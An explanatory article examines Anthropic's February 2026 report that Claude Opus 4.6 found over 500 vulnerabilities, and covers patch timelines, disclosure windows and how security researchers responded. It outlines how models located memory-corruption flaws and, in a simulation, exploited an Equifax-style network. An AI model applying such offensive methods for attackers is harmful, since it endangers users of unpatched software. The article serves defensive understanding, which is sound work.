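# Anthropic's February 2026 warning that software must be patched faster because attackers will have AI too

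## How is a software vulnerability found, patched and exploited?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to do something the program's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. A patch is a change to the program that removes the mistake, and users often install it months after someone first notices the mistake. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic argued that attackers would gain similar abilities, that defenders should move quickly while they still had a head start, and that the usual 90 days for patching a reported vulnerability might no longer be enough.

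### From discovery to installation

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the parties involved in handling a vulnerability: a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, sometimes a coordinator who carries messages between them, and a deployer, who runs the software and has to apply the patch. In an open-source project, the maintainers, who are often unpaid, do the vendor's job. They look after the code and decide what goes into it.

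People look for vulnerabilities by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is good at finding memory corruption. A program reserves a stretch of memory for each piece of data, but languages such as C do little to stop it from writing past the end of that stretch or using the stretch after releasing it. These errors usually cause a crash, but an attacker who can choose what data ends up in the wrong place may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was public, and attributed roughly 35% of them to memory errors.

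An input that makes the program crash is a proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real but doesn't give anyone control. An exploit is a working program or input that gives access or control. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a lot more work.

After a crash, somebody still has to establish whether the vulnerability is real, how serious it is and what to patch first. This is called triage, and it tends to happen more than once. In Anthropic's programme for reporting what Claude finds, every distinct crash or suspicion that the model produces counts as a "candidate" (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms help to sort the candidates, and a private report then goes to the maintainers, who may be slow to acknowledge it because they are receiving so many others. A finding can count as real even if it repeats a known one or the maintainer declines to patch it.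 Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer may each rate its severity.

"High severity" often refers to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and higher scores are critical, according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The score describes the flaw but not how likely anyone is to attack it, and NVD warns that it does not measure risk. When a vendor withholds details, NVD assumes the worst, so a vulnerability with no public details gets a 10.0. Anthropic's programme uses the term more loosely, for an assessor's judgement of impact on a four-grade scale.

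A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a shared international catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE-2026-31431, for example, is the Linux vulnerability nicknamed Copy Fail. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), vendors, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams can all qualify to assign numbers, and many of those who do are vendors numbering vulnerabilities in their own products. The assigner's severity score is now often the only one, because in April 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), stopped routinely adding its own score where the submitter had already supplied one. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not keep up.

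Then someone has to write the patch, and how long that takes depends on the mistake. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) pointed out that a design flaw takes longer to fix than a simple case of memory corruption. Google also admitted there that it had missed reasonable dates itself because of unexpected dependencies, complicated code and mix-ups. Testing takes time too, and skipping it is risky. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, recalls several times when a first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

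A vulnerability is "patched upstream" once the patch is in the project's own code and released, but the patch still has to reach users. One example is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many organisations package and ship in their own versions. The kernel's security team finds the right developer, gets the patch written and merges it into the main copy of the code. After that, the kernel developer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, "our role is over". The team announces nothing to anyone, so whoever ships Linux to users has to notice the patch, fit it to their own version, test it and send it out. Project Zero has run into the same delay with the makers of chips and their drivers. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, named it the "upstream patch gap", meaning that a patch exists but the companies that supply the finished product have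 not yet put it in.

A finished patch may wait for a scheduled release. Microsoft ships most Windows patches on the second Tuesday of each month, with exceptions for the most critical vulnerabilities and those already under attack. Mozilla's Firefox browser is open source, so its patches can appear in public code well before the version that contains them. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 of these patches and found a median wait of 19 days. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, regard that as fast.

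The last step is installing the patch, which the vendor doesn't control unless the software updates itself. Even then, someone usually has to restart something. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11. That is relatively fast. Industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance windows, uptime guarantees, or firmware that only the manufacturer can change, so they can stay unpatched long after other machines have been updated.

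### The attacker's two chances

Before a patch exists, an attacker has to find the vulnerability without help. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people responsible for patching the software, so called because they have had no days to deal with it. Google's threat analysts instead use the term for any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and Charrier and colleagues used this definition to count their 90 cases. The difference matters in the weeks after someone privately reports a vulnerability to the vendor. It is then no longer a zero-day under the stricter definition, because the vendor knows about it, but users are no safer than before the report.

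The risk during those weeks depends on rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone else already knows about. If rediscovery never happened, a vendor could take as long as it liked to release a patch. Project Zero says it can seldom tell whether an attacker had already found a particular vulnerability, but that rediscovery happens regularly enough for the team to base its disclosure policy on it.

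Attackers get their other chance when the patch is released. Fixing a mistake means changing the code that contains it, and anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what changed. With open-source software, the changed lines are public. With closed software such as Windows, the attacker has to compare the program files before and after the update, which is harder because they lack the names and structure that make source code readable. Either way, the attacker can search a few places instead of an enormous program. Keeping quiet about a change's purpose offers limited protection, since Project Zero treats a public source patch as "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even when it isn't labelled as a security fix.

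An N-day is a vulnerability that is public, usually because a patch exists, but is still open on systems that have not installed the patch. N is the number of days since the vulnerability became public. The patch gap is the time between a patch becoming public and a given user installing it. (Willis counts from the release instead, which can give a much shorter figure for open-source software.) N-days do a large share of the real damage. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread through a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. Attackers can now work from a patch far faster than that, but the mechanism is the same. A patch protects users who install it, but attackers can study it to learn how to attack those who haven't.

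### Why 90 days?

If someone who finds a vulnerability tells nobody, users remain exposed to the next person who finds it, who may exploit it. Publishing all the details immediately, known as full disclosure, lets careful users switch off the affected feature and pressures the vendor, but it also gives attackers the details before a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maintainer or vendor privately and publishes the details after an agreed time, called the disclosure window.

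The disclosure window needs a fixed end because vendors delayed patches when there wasn't one. Google complained in 2010 that some vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to put off patches indefinitely, sometimes for years. Project Zero's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many patches took over six months while some never came. A deadline pressures the vendor to act, since its customers will read about the vulnerability whether or not there is a patch. It also promises the vendor time to fix the vulnerability properly before it is made public.

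The choice of 90 days was arbitrary. CERT/CC (2000) had announced a limit of 45 days, and Google proposed 60 for critical vulnerabilities in 2010. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day rule to the rest of the company, it called the figure "middle-of-the-road", between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, another disclosure programme. CERT/CC still keeps to 45 days, and in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* it defends that limit against calls for a shorter one because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet.

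Project Zero told Apple about several vulnerabilities on 30 October 2026, and its *Reporting Transparency* list gives the deadline as 28 January 2027, 90 days later. If attackers are already using a vulnerability, the team allows seven days instead.

The pressure seems to work. By July 2025 vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 vulnerabilities in Project Zero's count, in some cases with a 14-day grace period. That rate probably overstates how well deadlines work in general, because Project Zero is a famous team and vendors know it will publish. It acknowledges that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. An unpaid maintainer with many reports to handle may find a deadline harder to meet.

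The deadline also puts direct pressure only on the vendor to produce a patch, not on users to install it. From 2021, Project Zero tried to allow for this by withholding the details of a vulnerability for 30 days after a patch came out. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026.

### One vulnerability, day by day

Suppose a finder reports a vulnerability in an open-source program on day 0. The patch becomes visible in the public code on day 40, the project releases a version containing it on day 59, and one user installs that version on day 75. These numbers are invented, but the 19 days between the patch becoming visible and the release match the Firefox median.

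| Days | Where the patch is | Is the user exposed? | How an attacker can learn of the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Not yet public: the maintainer is checking the report and writing the patch | Yes | By finding the same mistake independently |
| 40 to 59 | In the public code, but not in any release | Yes | Also by reading the patch |
| 59 to 75 | In a release that the user has not installed | Yes | Also by comparing the two releases |
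| From 75 | On the user's machine | No | Too late for this user |

The user is exposed for all 75 days, and was also exposed before day 0 for as long as their version had contained the mistake. For 35 of the 75 days, called the patch gap, an attacker can use the patch to work out how to exploit the mistake. For the first 19 days of the patch gap, no release containing the fix is available yet.

If the maintainer works twice as fast and finishes the patch in 20 days, the user installs it on day 55 instead of day 75, but the patch gap is still 35 days. If the maintainer takes the original 40 days and the project releases the new version as soon as the patch is public, the user installs it on day 56 and the gap shrinks to 16 days. The 40 days before the patch don't change. If the only change is that the user installs on the day of release, the user is safe from day 59, but is still exposed for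 19 days to anyone reading the public code. Each improvement shortens only its own stage, and different people have to make each one.

Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the details of the vulnerability are published on day 90, regardless of when the patch appeared. The user in the example, who installed the patch on day 75, has been safe for 15 days by then. A user who waits until day 120 is exposed for 30 days after the full description becomes public. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a 60-day window for February 2027, as a step towards 30 days. With a 60-day window, the software project would meet the deadline with one day to spare, and the description would be public 15 days before the user in the example installed the patch.

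## What did Anthropic say in February 2026, and on what evidence?

Anthropic spread its case across several documents over about two weeks. On 5 February 2026, the company released Claude Opus 4.6. The same day, its Frontier Red Team, which tests how its models might be misused, published the post reporting the 500 vulnerabilities, and the team's head, Logan Graham, talked to the news site Axios. On 20 February, the company announced Claude Code Security, a product for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Anthropic had made its plainest request for faster patching in January, when writing about a different experiment.

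### What Anthropic asked for

The red team's post, by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, is mostly about finding vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 did this so well, in their view, that defenders should "move quickly" and secure as much code as possible "while the window exists". They thought that language models might soon overtake expert human researchers in speed and scale. They also thought that the customs of disclosure would have to change, because the usual 90 days "may not hold up against the speed and volume of LLM-discovered bugs". (LLM is short for large language model, the kind of AI that Claude is.)

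Graham explained the urgency in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*: "It's a race between defenders and attackers". He wanted defenders to have the tools as soon as possible, and he expected the models to get much better at this work. In its launch announcement for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was critical that defenders use models like Claude to "help level the playing field".

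These remarks only make sense if attackers will have such models too, but on 5 February the company mostly left readers to infer that. Carlini and colleagues mention misuse and "dual-use risk" but don't predict that attackers would find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic made that prediction two weeks later in *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), which announced Claude Code Security. The company expected AI to speed up attackers' search for vulnerabilities, but thought that "defenders who move quickly" could find the same ones first and patch them.

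None of these February texts includes a request for the people who run software to install patches sooner. Carlini and colleagues use "patches" to mean changes to a project's own code, which must then be distributed to users.

Anthropic had explicitly asked for faster patching a few weeks earlier, in a January post about attacks on simulated networks. The security writer Schneier (2026) quoted the main passages in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*. Older Claude models had needed purpose-built tools to attack networks of dozens of computers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with standard open-source tools. One network imitated the break-in at Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, which had not yet patched the publicly known vulnerability that its attackers used. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerability, wrote an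 exploit for it without looking anything up, and took all of the simulated personal data. It did this in two of five attempts, according to a passage from the post that a commenter quoted under Schneier's article. Anthropic said the result showed the importance of "promptly patching known vulnerabilities".

The Hacker News set this January advice beside the February findings when it covered the launch of Opus 4.6. The two fit together, but they concern different vulnerabilities and require action from different people. The January advice is about N-days, which already have a patch that users only need to install. In February the company wrote about vulnerabilities that nobody had reported yet. Someone has to find these and a maintainer has to patch them before users can do anything.

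### The window and the 90 days

Carlini and colleagues never define "the window", give a date for its end, or set a target for how fast anyone should patch. The phrase most naturally suggests that defenders had a head start, but it is hard to tell from the February texts what the head start consisted of.

It can't have been exclusive access to the model, because Opus 4.6 went on sale the day the post appeared, through Claude's website, its programming interface and the major cloud platforms, from $5 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It also wasn't a period before attackers had any AI. Graham told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, that attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses faster than ever. The wish to "level the playing field" even suggests that defenders were behind.

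It remains possible that attackers were slower than defenders to adopt the best models, that Anthropic's safeguards against misuse held them back, or that unmonitored models were weaker. Each advantage would run out at a different time, and the last would depend on what other developers release, which Anthropic doesn't control. So the claim that there was a window is hard to test as it stands.

Restricting access is one way to deliberately create a head start. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, reported that OpenAI did some of this on the same day. OpenAI rated its new GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, delayed full API access, and reserved more sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. Anthropic made Opus 4.6 generally available and relied on detecting misuse.

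Carlini and colleagues also leave open whether the 90-day deadline should be shorter or longer. They give two reasons for doubting the custom, speed and volume, which support opposite changes. If AI finds vulnerabilities quickly, someone else is more likely to find the same one within the 90 days, which is a reason to shorten the deadline. If AI finds a great many vulnerabilities, maintainers will have longer queues, which is a reason to extend it. Carlini and colleagues ask for "workflows that can keep pace", which is compatible with either change, and they don't propose a new number.

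### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Taken together, the January and February texts support an argument along these lines:

1. AI models can find serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested software, in large numbers and without special preparation.
2. Attackers will have similar models and will use them to find some of the same vulnerabilities.
3. Attackers can also use AI to exploit vulnerabilities that are already public, fast enough to catch users who are slow to install patches.
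4. Maintainers and users are able to patch faster than they do now, and the attacks this prevents would do more harm than the haste.
5. The 90-day disclosure window grew up around discoveries made at human speed and in human numbers, and may not suit discoveries made by AI.
6. Defenders have an advantage at present, and it will not last.

Anthropic concluded that defenders should use AI now to find and patch as many vulnerabilities as they can, that users should install patches sooner, and that disclosure norms should change.

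Anthropic asserted the first premise outright and spent most of the 5 February post supporting it. It stated the second on 20 February. The third comes from the January experiment, though "fast enough" goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested, because a simulated network has no administrator trying to install a patch first. Carlini and colleagues hedged the fifth with "may", and the sixth is an interpretation of their remark about the window.

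The argument needs a fourth premise, which nobody at Anthropic stated, that people can patch faster without causing comparable damage. The company had some reason for caution here. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which Anthropic published the previous October, described patching as harder than finding vulnerabilities, because a patch has to remove the vulnerability without changing the program's intended behavior, which the model has to work out from the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to patch a set of known vulnerabilities, a Claude model acting as judge found 15% of its patches equivalent to the human-written ones. That figure may be too low, since a vulnerability can have several correct patches and the test gave credit only for matching one of them. Even so, the model was far from good enough for maintainers to leave it to patch by itself.

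The three parts of the conclusion don't all depend on the same premises. The advice to install patches sooner depends only on the third and fourth. It would hold even if Claude had never found a new vulnerability, and it was already good advice after Equifax and WannaCry. Searching code now is good advice only if the first two premises hold and someone is available to write the patches.

The sixth premise is the reason to act now, and it could be wrong in two ways. If defenders' advantage will last, there is less need to hurry. If attackers have already caught up, there is more need to hurry, but defenders can no longer expect to find most of the vulnerabilities first.

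### How Claude searched for vulnerabilities

Carlini and colleagues put Claude in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it Python, the usual command-line utilities and vulnerability analysis tools such as fuzzers and debuggers (programs for pausing other programs and looking inside them), but no special instructions for using them. They also didn't use a custom harness, which is extra software that can steer a model towards likely vulnerabilities. Graham says in Nolan's article that the researchers set the goal and let the model choose its own methods.

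This simple setup is relevant to the second premise because anyone who could get past the safeguards could have attempted a similar search with ordinary tools, without a harness that took specialists months to build. With more tools, the model could probably have found more than 500. But Anthropic still chose the projects, paid for the computing and supplied people to check the results, and an attacker would have to find a substitute for all three.

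The researchers concentrated on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to confirm. It usually causes a crash, and tools called sanitizers can detect many of the cases that don't. Logic errors are harder to check automatically because the program keeps working. If a web shop lets one customer read another's invoices, nothing crashes, and a tester has to know that the invoices were supposed to be private.

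Focusing on memory corruption makes the count more trustworthy but narrower. It provides little evidence of how well Opus 4.6 found other kinds of mistake, which made up most of the vulnerabilities in Charrier and colleagues' count for 2025.

A crash isn't always serious, so Claude next criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and reprioritised the rest. Anthropic's security researchers then checked every vulnerability in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. As the findings accumulated, the company brought in outside researchers to help with both. Carlini and colleagues designed the process to keep false reports to a minimum, because maintainers were already receiving many reports of problems that AI models had made up.

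These checks make it unlikely that many of the 500 were imaginary. The efficiency of the search is much harder to judge, because Carlini and colleagues don't report how many projects they searched, how many attempts they made, what it cost, or how many of the possible vulnerabilities Claude flagged turned out not to be real. They say that some of the projects had been fuzzed for years, using millions of hours of computing time, but not how many of the 500 came from those projects. A few hundred vulnerabilities in heavily tested software would be a more striking result than the same number in small libraries that nobody had examined closely.

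CyberGym, a benchmark made from real open-source projects, provides some of the missing context. In its main task, a model must reproduce a known vulnerability from a rough description. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of these tasks with a single attempt and a spending limit of $2, and on 66.7% with 30 attempts, which cost about $45 per task. Anthropic also had Sonnet 4.5 look for new vulnerabilities in the same projects. It found them in 5% of the projects with one attempt and in over 33% with 30 attempts.

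Four months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied Opus 4.6, reported that the new model reproduced 66% of the known vulnerabilities on the first attempt. Sonnet 4.5 had needed 30 attempts to reach about the same rate. The comparison is rough because the spending limits may have differed, but it fits Graham's expectation of further progress better than it fits a plateau.

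### Three vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed

Carlini and colleagues described three of the findings in detail, after the maintainers had patched them. They chose these three to show what a language model can do that older tools can't.

Ghostscript is a program that processes PDF files and files in PostScript, an older format for printing. Claude first tried fuzzing it, then read through its code, and found nothing important either way. It then searched the project's commit history, the public record of every change to the code, and found a change that had fixed a security problem. It looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, found a place where the programmers hadn't patched it, and produced a file that made Ghostscript crash.

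In OpenSC, a tool for working with smart cards, fuzzing and a first reading of the code again found nothing. Claude then searched for instructions that programmers often misuse, and found a line that joined pieces of text without checking that the result would fit in the space reserved for it. Fuzzers had rarely run that line because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold, but Claude could identify it as suspicious by reading the code.

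CGIF, a library for handling GIF images, had a subtler vulnerability. Its programmers had assumed that compressing an image always makes the data smaller, which is nearly always true. Claude used its knowledge of the compression method to work out when the data would grow instead, and built an image that proved it. Carlini and colleagues point out that testing every line of CGIF, and every branch where the program chooses between two paths, could still have missed the vulnerability because it appears only after a particular sequence of operations.

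These examples are good evidence that Opus 4.6 could find vulnerabilities that fuzzers miss, and that it did so by something much like a human researcher's reasoning. They are weaker evidence of how often this happened, because Anthropic picked these three cases out of more than 500 for being instructive. Many of the others may be simple mistakes that a fuzzer would have caught if run for long enough.

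Claude found the Ghostscript vulnerability by studying an old patch. An attacker with a similar model could start from the same patch, and would have no reason to tell the maintainers. Patching one instance of a mistake may therefore help attackers find others that are still unfixed. The post doesn't discuss this risk at length.

### Severity, secrecy and exploits

Anthropic and the people it had brought in judged the 500 vulnerabilities to be "high-severity". Carlini and colleagues don't define the term or mention a scoring system. They didn't necessarily exaggerate, but maintainers know better than outsiders how people use their software, and may disagree about what an attacker could achieve. Outside ratings exist for a later project. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities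 in Firefox and that Mozilla had rated 14 of them high-severity.

Anthropic's description of the findings soon became looser. On 5 February it said it had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, "some" of which had gone undetected for decades. On 20 February it wrote of over 500 vulnerabilities, "bugs that had gone undetected for decades", which implied that all of them had. The earlier version is more reliable because it is more careful and came from the people who did the work.

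Most of the 500 vulnerabilities were still secret and unpatched at the end of the month. Anthropic said on 5 February that it had begun reporting them and that its first patches were going in. On 20 February it said it was still working with maintainers on triage and disclosure. Guy Azari, a former security researcher at Microsoft, counted two or three patched vulnerabilities and no CVE numbers, according to Slashdot's *AI Can Find Hundreds of Software Bugs*.

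Anthropic kept the details private, in line with coordinated disclosure, so in February outsiders could examine only a handful of cases and had to take the total on trust. Few patches had been released, so the work had made few users safer by then.

The post also contains no exploit for any of the 500 vulnerabilities. Claude made only proofs of concept for Ghostscript and CGIF, and some of the vulnerabilities may never help an attacker take control of a machine. Axios described the findings as ranging from vulnerabilities that could crash a system to ones that could corrupt memory.

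Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 could write some exploits. Anthropic tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. The model solved five of the seven challenges in the category closest to attacking software on a remote machine. It also solved nearly all the puzzles in Cybench, a public set, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its tests had become too easy to track further progress, and that the model's abilities might be useful to "both attackers and defenders". The company also reported that Opus 4.6 failed at many of the hardest tasks in the company's own trials.

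Contest puzzles are built to have a solution, and real systems are usually more complicated and better defended. In February there was strong evidence that Claude could find unknown vulnerabilities, but the evidence that it could exploit known ones came from puzzles and simulations. Anthropic had published little to show that Claude could find a new vulnerability in well-defended software and then exploit it.

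One outside check came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, which examined Opus 4.6 for a week before its release. It gave the model hundreds of security challenges and had it assist human experts with realistic tasks. Like Anthropic, it found new vulnerabilities, both in open-source software and in software whose source code isn't public, and it planned to report them privately. This account comes from Anthropic, which doesn't give the number or severity of the vulnerabilities, or separate what the model found alone from what it found with an expert's help.

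### Claude Code Security

Two weeks after Graham told Axios that Anthropic was considering new tools for defenders, the company introduced Claude Code Security, which examines an organisation's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Organisations already do some of this with static analysis, which checks code against known bad patterns. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) explains that static analysis tools often miss problems because these patterns can't anticipate every variation of a mistake.

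Anthropic's product instead has Claude follow how the parts of a program interact and how data moves between them. Claude then tries to disprove each finding before an analyst sees it, rates its severity, and says how confident it is in the finding. A developer has to approve every patch. This requirement limits how much the product could speed up patching, but it is sensible given how Sonnet 4.5 had done at writing patches.

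The announcement cites the 500 vulnerabilities as proof of what Claude can do, but they support only part of what Anthropic promises of the product. Anthropic advertised it for finding mistakes in a program's business rules and faulty access controls. The red team had mostly left such logic errors aside because they are so hard to confirm. Anthropic also wrote that it had found Claude extremely effective at securing the company's own systems, but gave no figures.

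Anthropic had a commercial interest in the warning, since it was selling the kind of AI code-searching tool that it said defenders urgently needed. The preview was open to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, and Goldman called it the company's first product aimed at helping security teams keep up with the vulnerabilities they have to patch. SiliconANGLE linked it to that day's fall in security companies' shares, which suggests that investors took it seriously as competition. CrowdStrike fell almost 8% and Cloudflare a little over 8%. OpenAI had introduced a similar tool, Aardvark, about four months earlier, so Anthropic also had a rival to catch up with.

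This interest is a reason to look closely at the parts of the argument that Anthropic left vague, especially the window, because a seller can benefit from an unspecified deadline. It gives little reason to doubt the vulnerabilities themselves, since a file that crashes Ghostscript does so regardless of who profits, and the maintainers of all three example projects thought the problems real enough to patch. Organisations can also follow some of the advice, such as installing patches sooner, without buying anything from Anthropic.

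Open-source maintainers could apply for free access to Claude Code Security, and Anthropic promised to handle their applications faster. It was also giving them reports checked by a person, along with patches that a person had written or reviewed. These were probably more useful to a small volunteer project than the scanner, which would give its maintainers more findings to deal with, because some of that work was already done.

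## How did security researchers and commentators respond?

The first responses to Anthropic's post appeared within hours on 5 February 2026, mostly in public discussion threads, where many people took the post for an advertisement. By the end of March, Linux kernel developers said that most of the AI-generated reports they received were correct. By then, the argument had largely moved from whether the vulnerabilities were real to who would deal with them all.

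### Was it marketing?

The Axios story *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026) drew skeptical comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One user suspected that Anthropic had cherry-picked its three examples, and asked for the full list of CVE numbers and severity scores. Another, Topfi, wrote that five to ten fully documented cases, including the maintainers' reactions, would have been more impressive than a count of 500. Readers of Slashdot's *A New Era for Security?* (2026) gave the maximum score to a reply that asked, "So what are the 500 CVEs?"

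The technology reporter Dan Goodin asked security people for their views in a Mastodon post, *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who posts as GossiTheDog, replied that CVE numbers and links to the patches would have helped outsiders check the work. Another participant asked how many problems Claude had flagged to arrive at 500 vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues hadn't published that total. If Claude flagged 5,000 problems rather than 550, people had to throw out 4,500 false alarms instead of 50, and the same list of vulnerabilities took far more work to produce.

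Reid Wightman, who studies the security of industrial control systems, told Goodin that one of the three published examples didn't appear to be a vulnerability. He said the code used unsafe functions but he could see no way to exploit it, which fits the OpenSC case. A reader of Schneier's blog had similar doubts about OpenSC. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, posted to an open-source security mailing list on 20 February, Malcolm (2026) wrote that none of the three examples seemed to have a CVE number and that two of the patches didn't seem to be in any release. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how much the findings mattered.

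The OpenSC developers don't seem to have been very alarmed. They described the function as "a magnet" for static analysis tools and CVEs and replaced it with a safer one, so they may have wanted to stop the complaints more than to fix a real vulnerability. The doubts are weaker for Ghostscript and CGIF, because Claude had produced proofs of concept for both. One participant in Goodin's thread accused Anthropic of taking credit for a Ghostscript vulnerability that the developers had already patched. Another pointed out that Claude had used that patch to look for the same mistake elsewhere.

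Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, thought the findings were real but unremarkable. He argued that Claude had only found new instances of well-known kinds of mistake, which software could do with a database and some rules, and that a language model couldn't discover a kind people hadn't already described. The computer scientist David Chisnall also regarded the work as pattern matching, but he thought language models were well suited to it. He told Goodin that people who make a mistake in one place are likely to repeat it elsewhere, and that the OpenBSD project asks anyone who finds a security bug to look for similar ones. Hardly anyone does this by hand because it takes so much labour, so a model could be expensive to run and still be cheaper than a person. Even if Robinson is right, the warning largely holds, because attackers can exploit a familiar kind of mistake as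 easily as a new one.

Many commenters distrusted Anthropic's motive. "Create the problem, sell the solution", wrote one Hacker News user on the day of the post. Fifteen days later, Goldman reported on Claude Code Security, which gave critics more reason for suspicion. In the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's post, *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*, a user called lebovic (2026) agreed that the post was light on details and read like marketing, but considered the red team sincere and Opus 4.6 a real step up for security research. The user had been investigating an AI company's public interface when the model found a vulnerability in it after more than 100 uninterrupted steps. Earlier models would have needed a lot of prodding, lebovic said. This is a single anecdote, though it comes from someone who agreed with the critics' main complaint.

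Thomas Ptacek, who had spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, defended the findings against scoffers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog about AI, reposted his comment on 8 February. Ptacek wrote that the vulnerability researchers he talked to didn't think the findings were a joke. AI companies have so much money, he argued, that they can buy results in this field, so "Why would you think they were faking any of this?" That is a good argument that Anthropic didn't invent the findings outright, but the company could still have overstated how serious the vulnerabilities were.

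The best answer to the critics came on 6 March, when Mozilla, a named maintainer, confirmed that Claude had found serious flaws in Firefox, which is heavily tested. Anthropic had sent it 112 reports over two weeks, and Mozilla said it had fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude found, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Most of the reports therefore described real bugs, but only around a fifth described vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues found that the 14 flaws Mozilla rated high-severity came to almost a fifth of the browser's total for 2025.

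The Firefox reports don't settle the original count, though. Axios included the 112 reports among the 500 findings. If that is right, the 500 can't all have been high-severity by the maintainers' ratings. Ben Asher and colleagues describe the Firefox work separately, so Axios may have merged two projects.

People who asked for CVE numbers and error rates doubted Anthropic's premise that AI models can find many serious vulnerabilities. Few of them discussed the advice to install existing patches sooner, which doesn't depend on that premise.

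### Was it too late?

Carlini and colleagues had written that language models "may soon" overtake expert human researchers in speed and scale. Josh Bressers, who is vice-president of security at Anchore and previously worked on security response at the Linux company Red Hat, replied that this had "probably already happened" (Bressers, 2026). He wrote in *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, on his blog AI Skeptic, that the bar was low because reading code for vulnerabilities is extremely difficult for people.

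Schneier introduced the findings with "This is amazing" in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) and added little else. Months earlier, Heather Adkins of Google and Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security company, had warned that AI would find vulnerabilities faster than existing security processes could handle.

In late March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the people who receive vulnerability reports for the Linux kernel, told Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, that AI bug reports used to be obviously wrong or poor. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched", he said, and the security teams of other big open-source projects were telling him the same. He didn't know whether the tools had improved or more people had started looking.

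Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the Linux kernel's security list, described the increase in reports in a comment on LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers. The list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the increase was all "slop", meaning worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct.

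These reports came from many groups using different tools, so they support the general claim about AI much better than they support Anthropic's count of 500. Tarreau also dated the change to the beginning of the year, a month before Opus 4.6 came out. If he is right, outsiders were already doing this kind of search when Anthropic warned that they soon might. He added that cases of two people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before, now occurred daily, and that the bugs were "within reach from criminals".

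Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, gave the fullest version of this view on 30 March. He expected AI agents to transform exploit writing within a few months. He argued that few people can write good exploits, and that they have focused their attention on web browsers and phones, where a working exploit is worth the most. Routers, printers and hospital equipment were easier targets but seldom worth an expert's time. Companies had counted on that neglect, perhaps without noticing, when they decided how much risk to accept. Once an agent can do the expert's work for very little money, attackers can "just aim at everything" instead of choosing targets.

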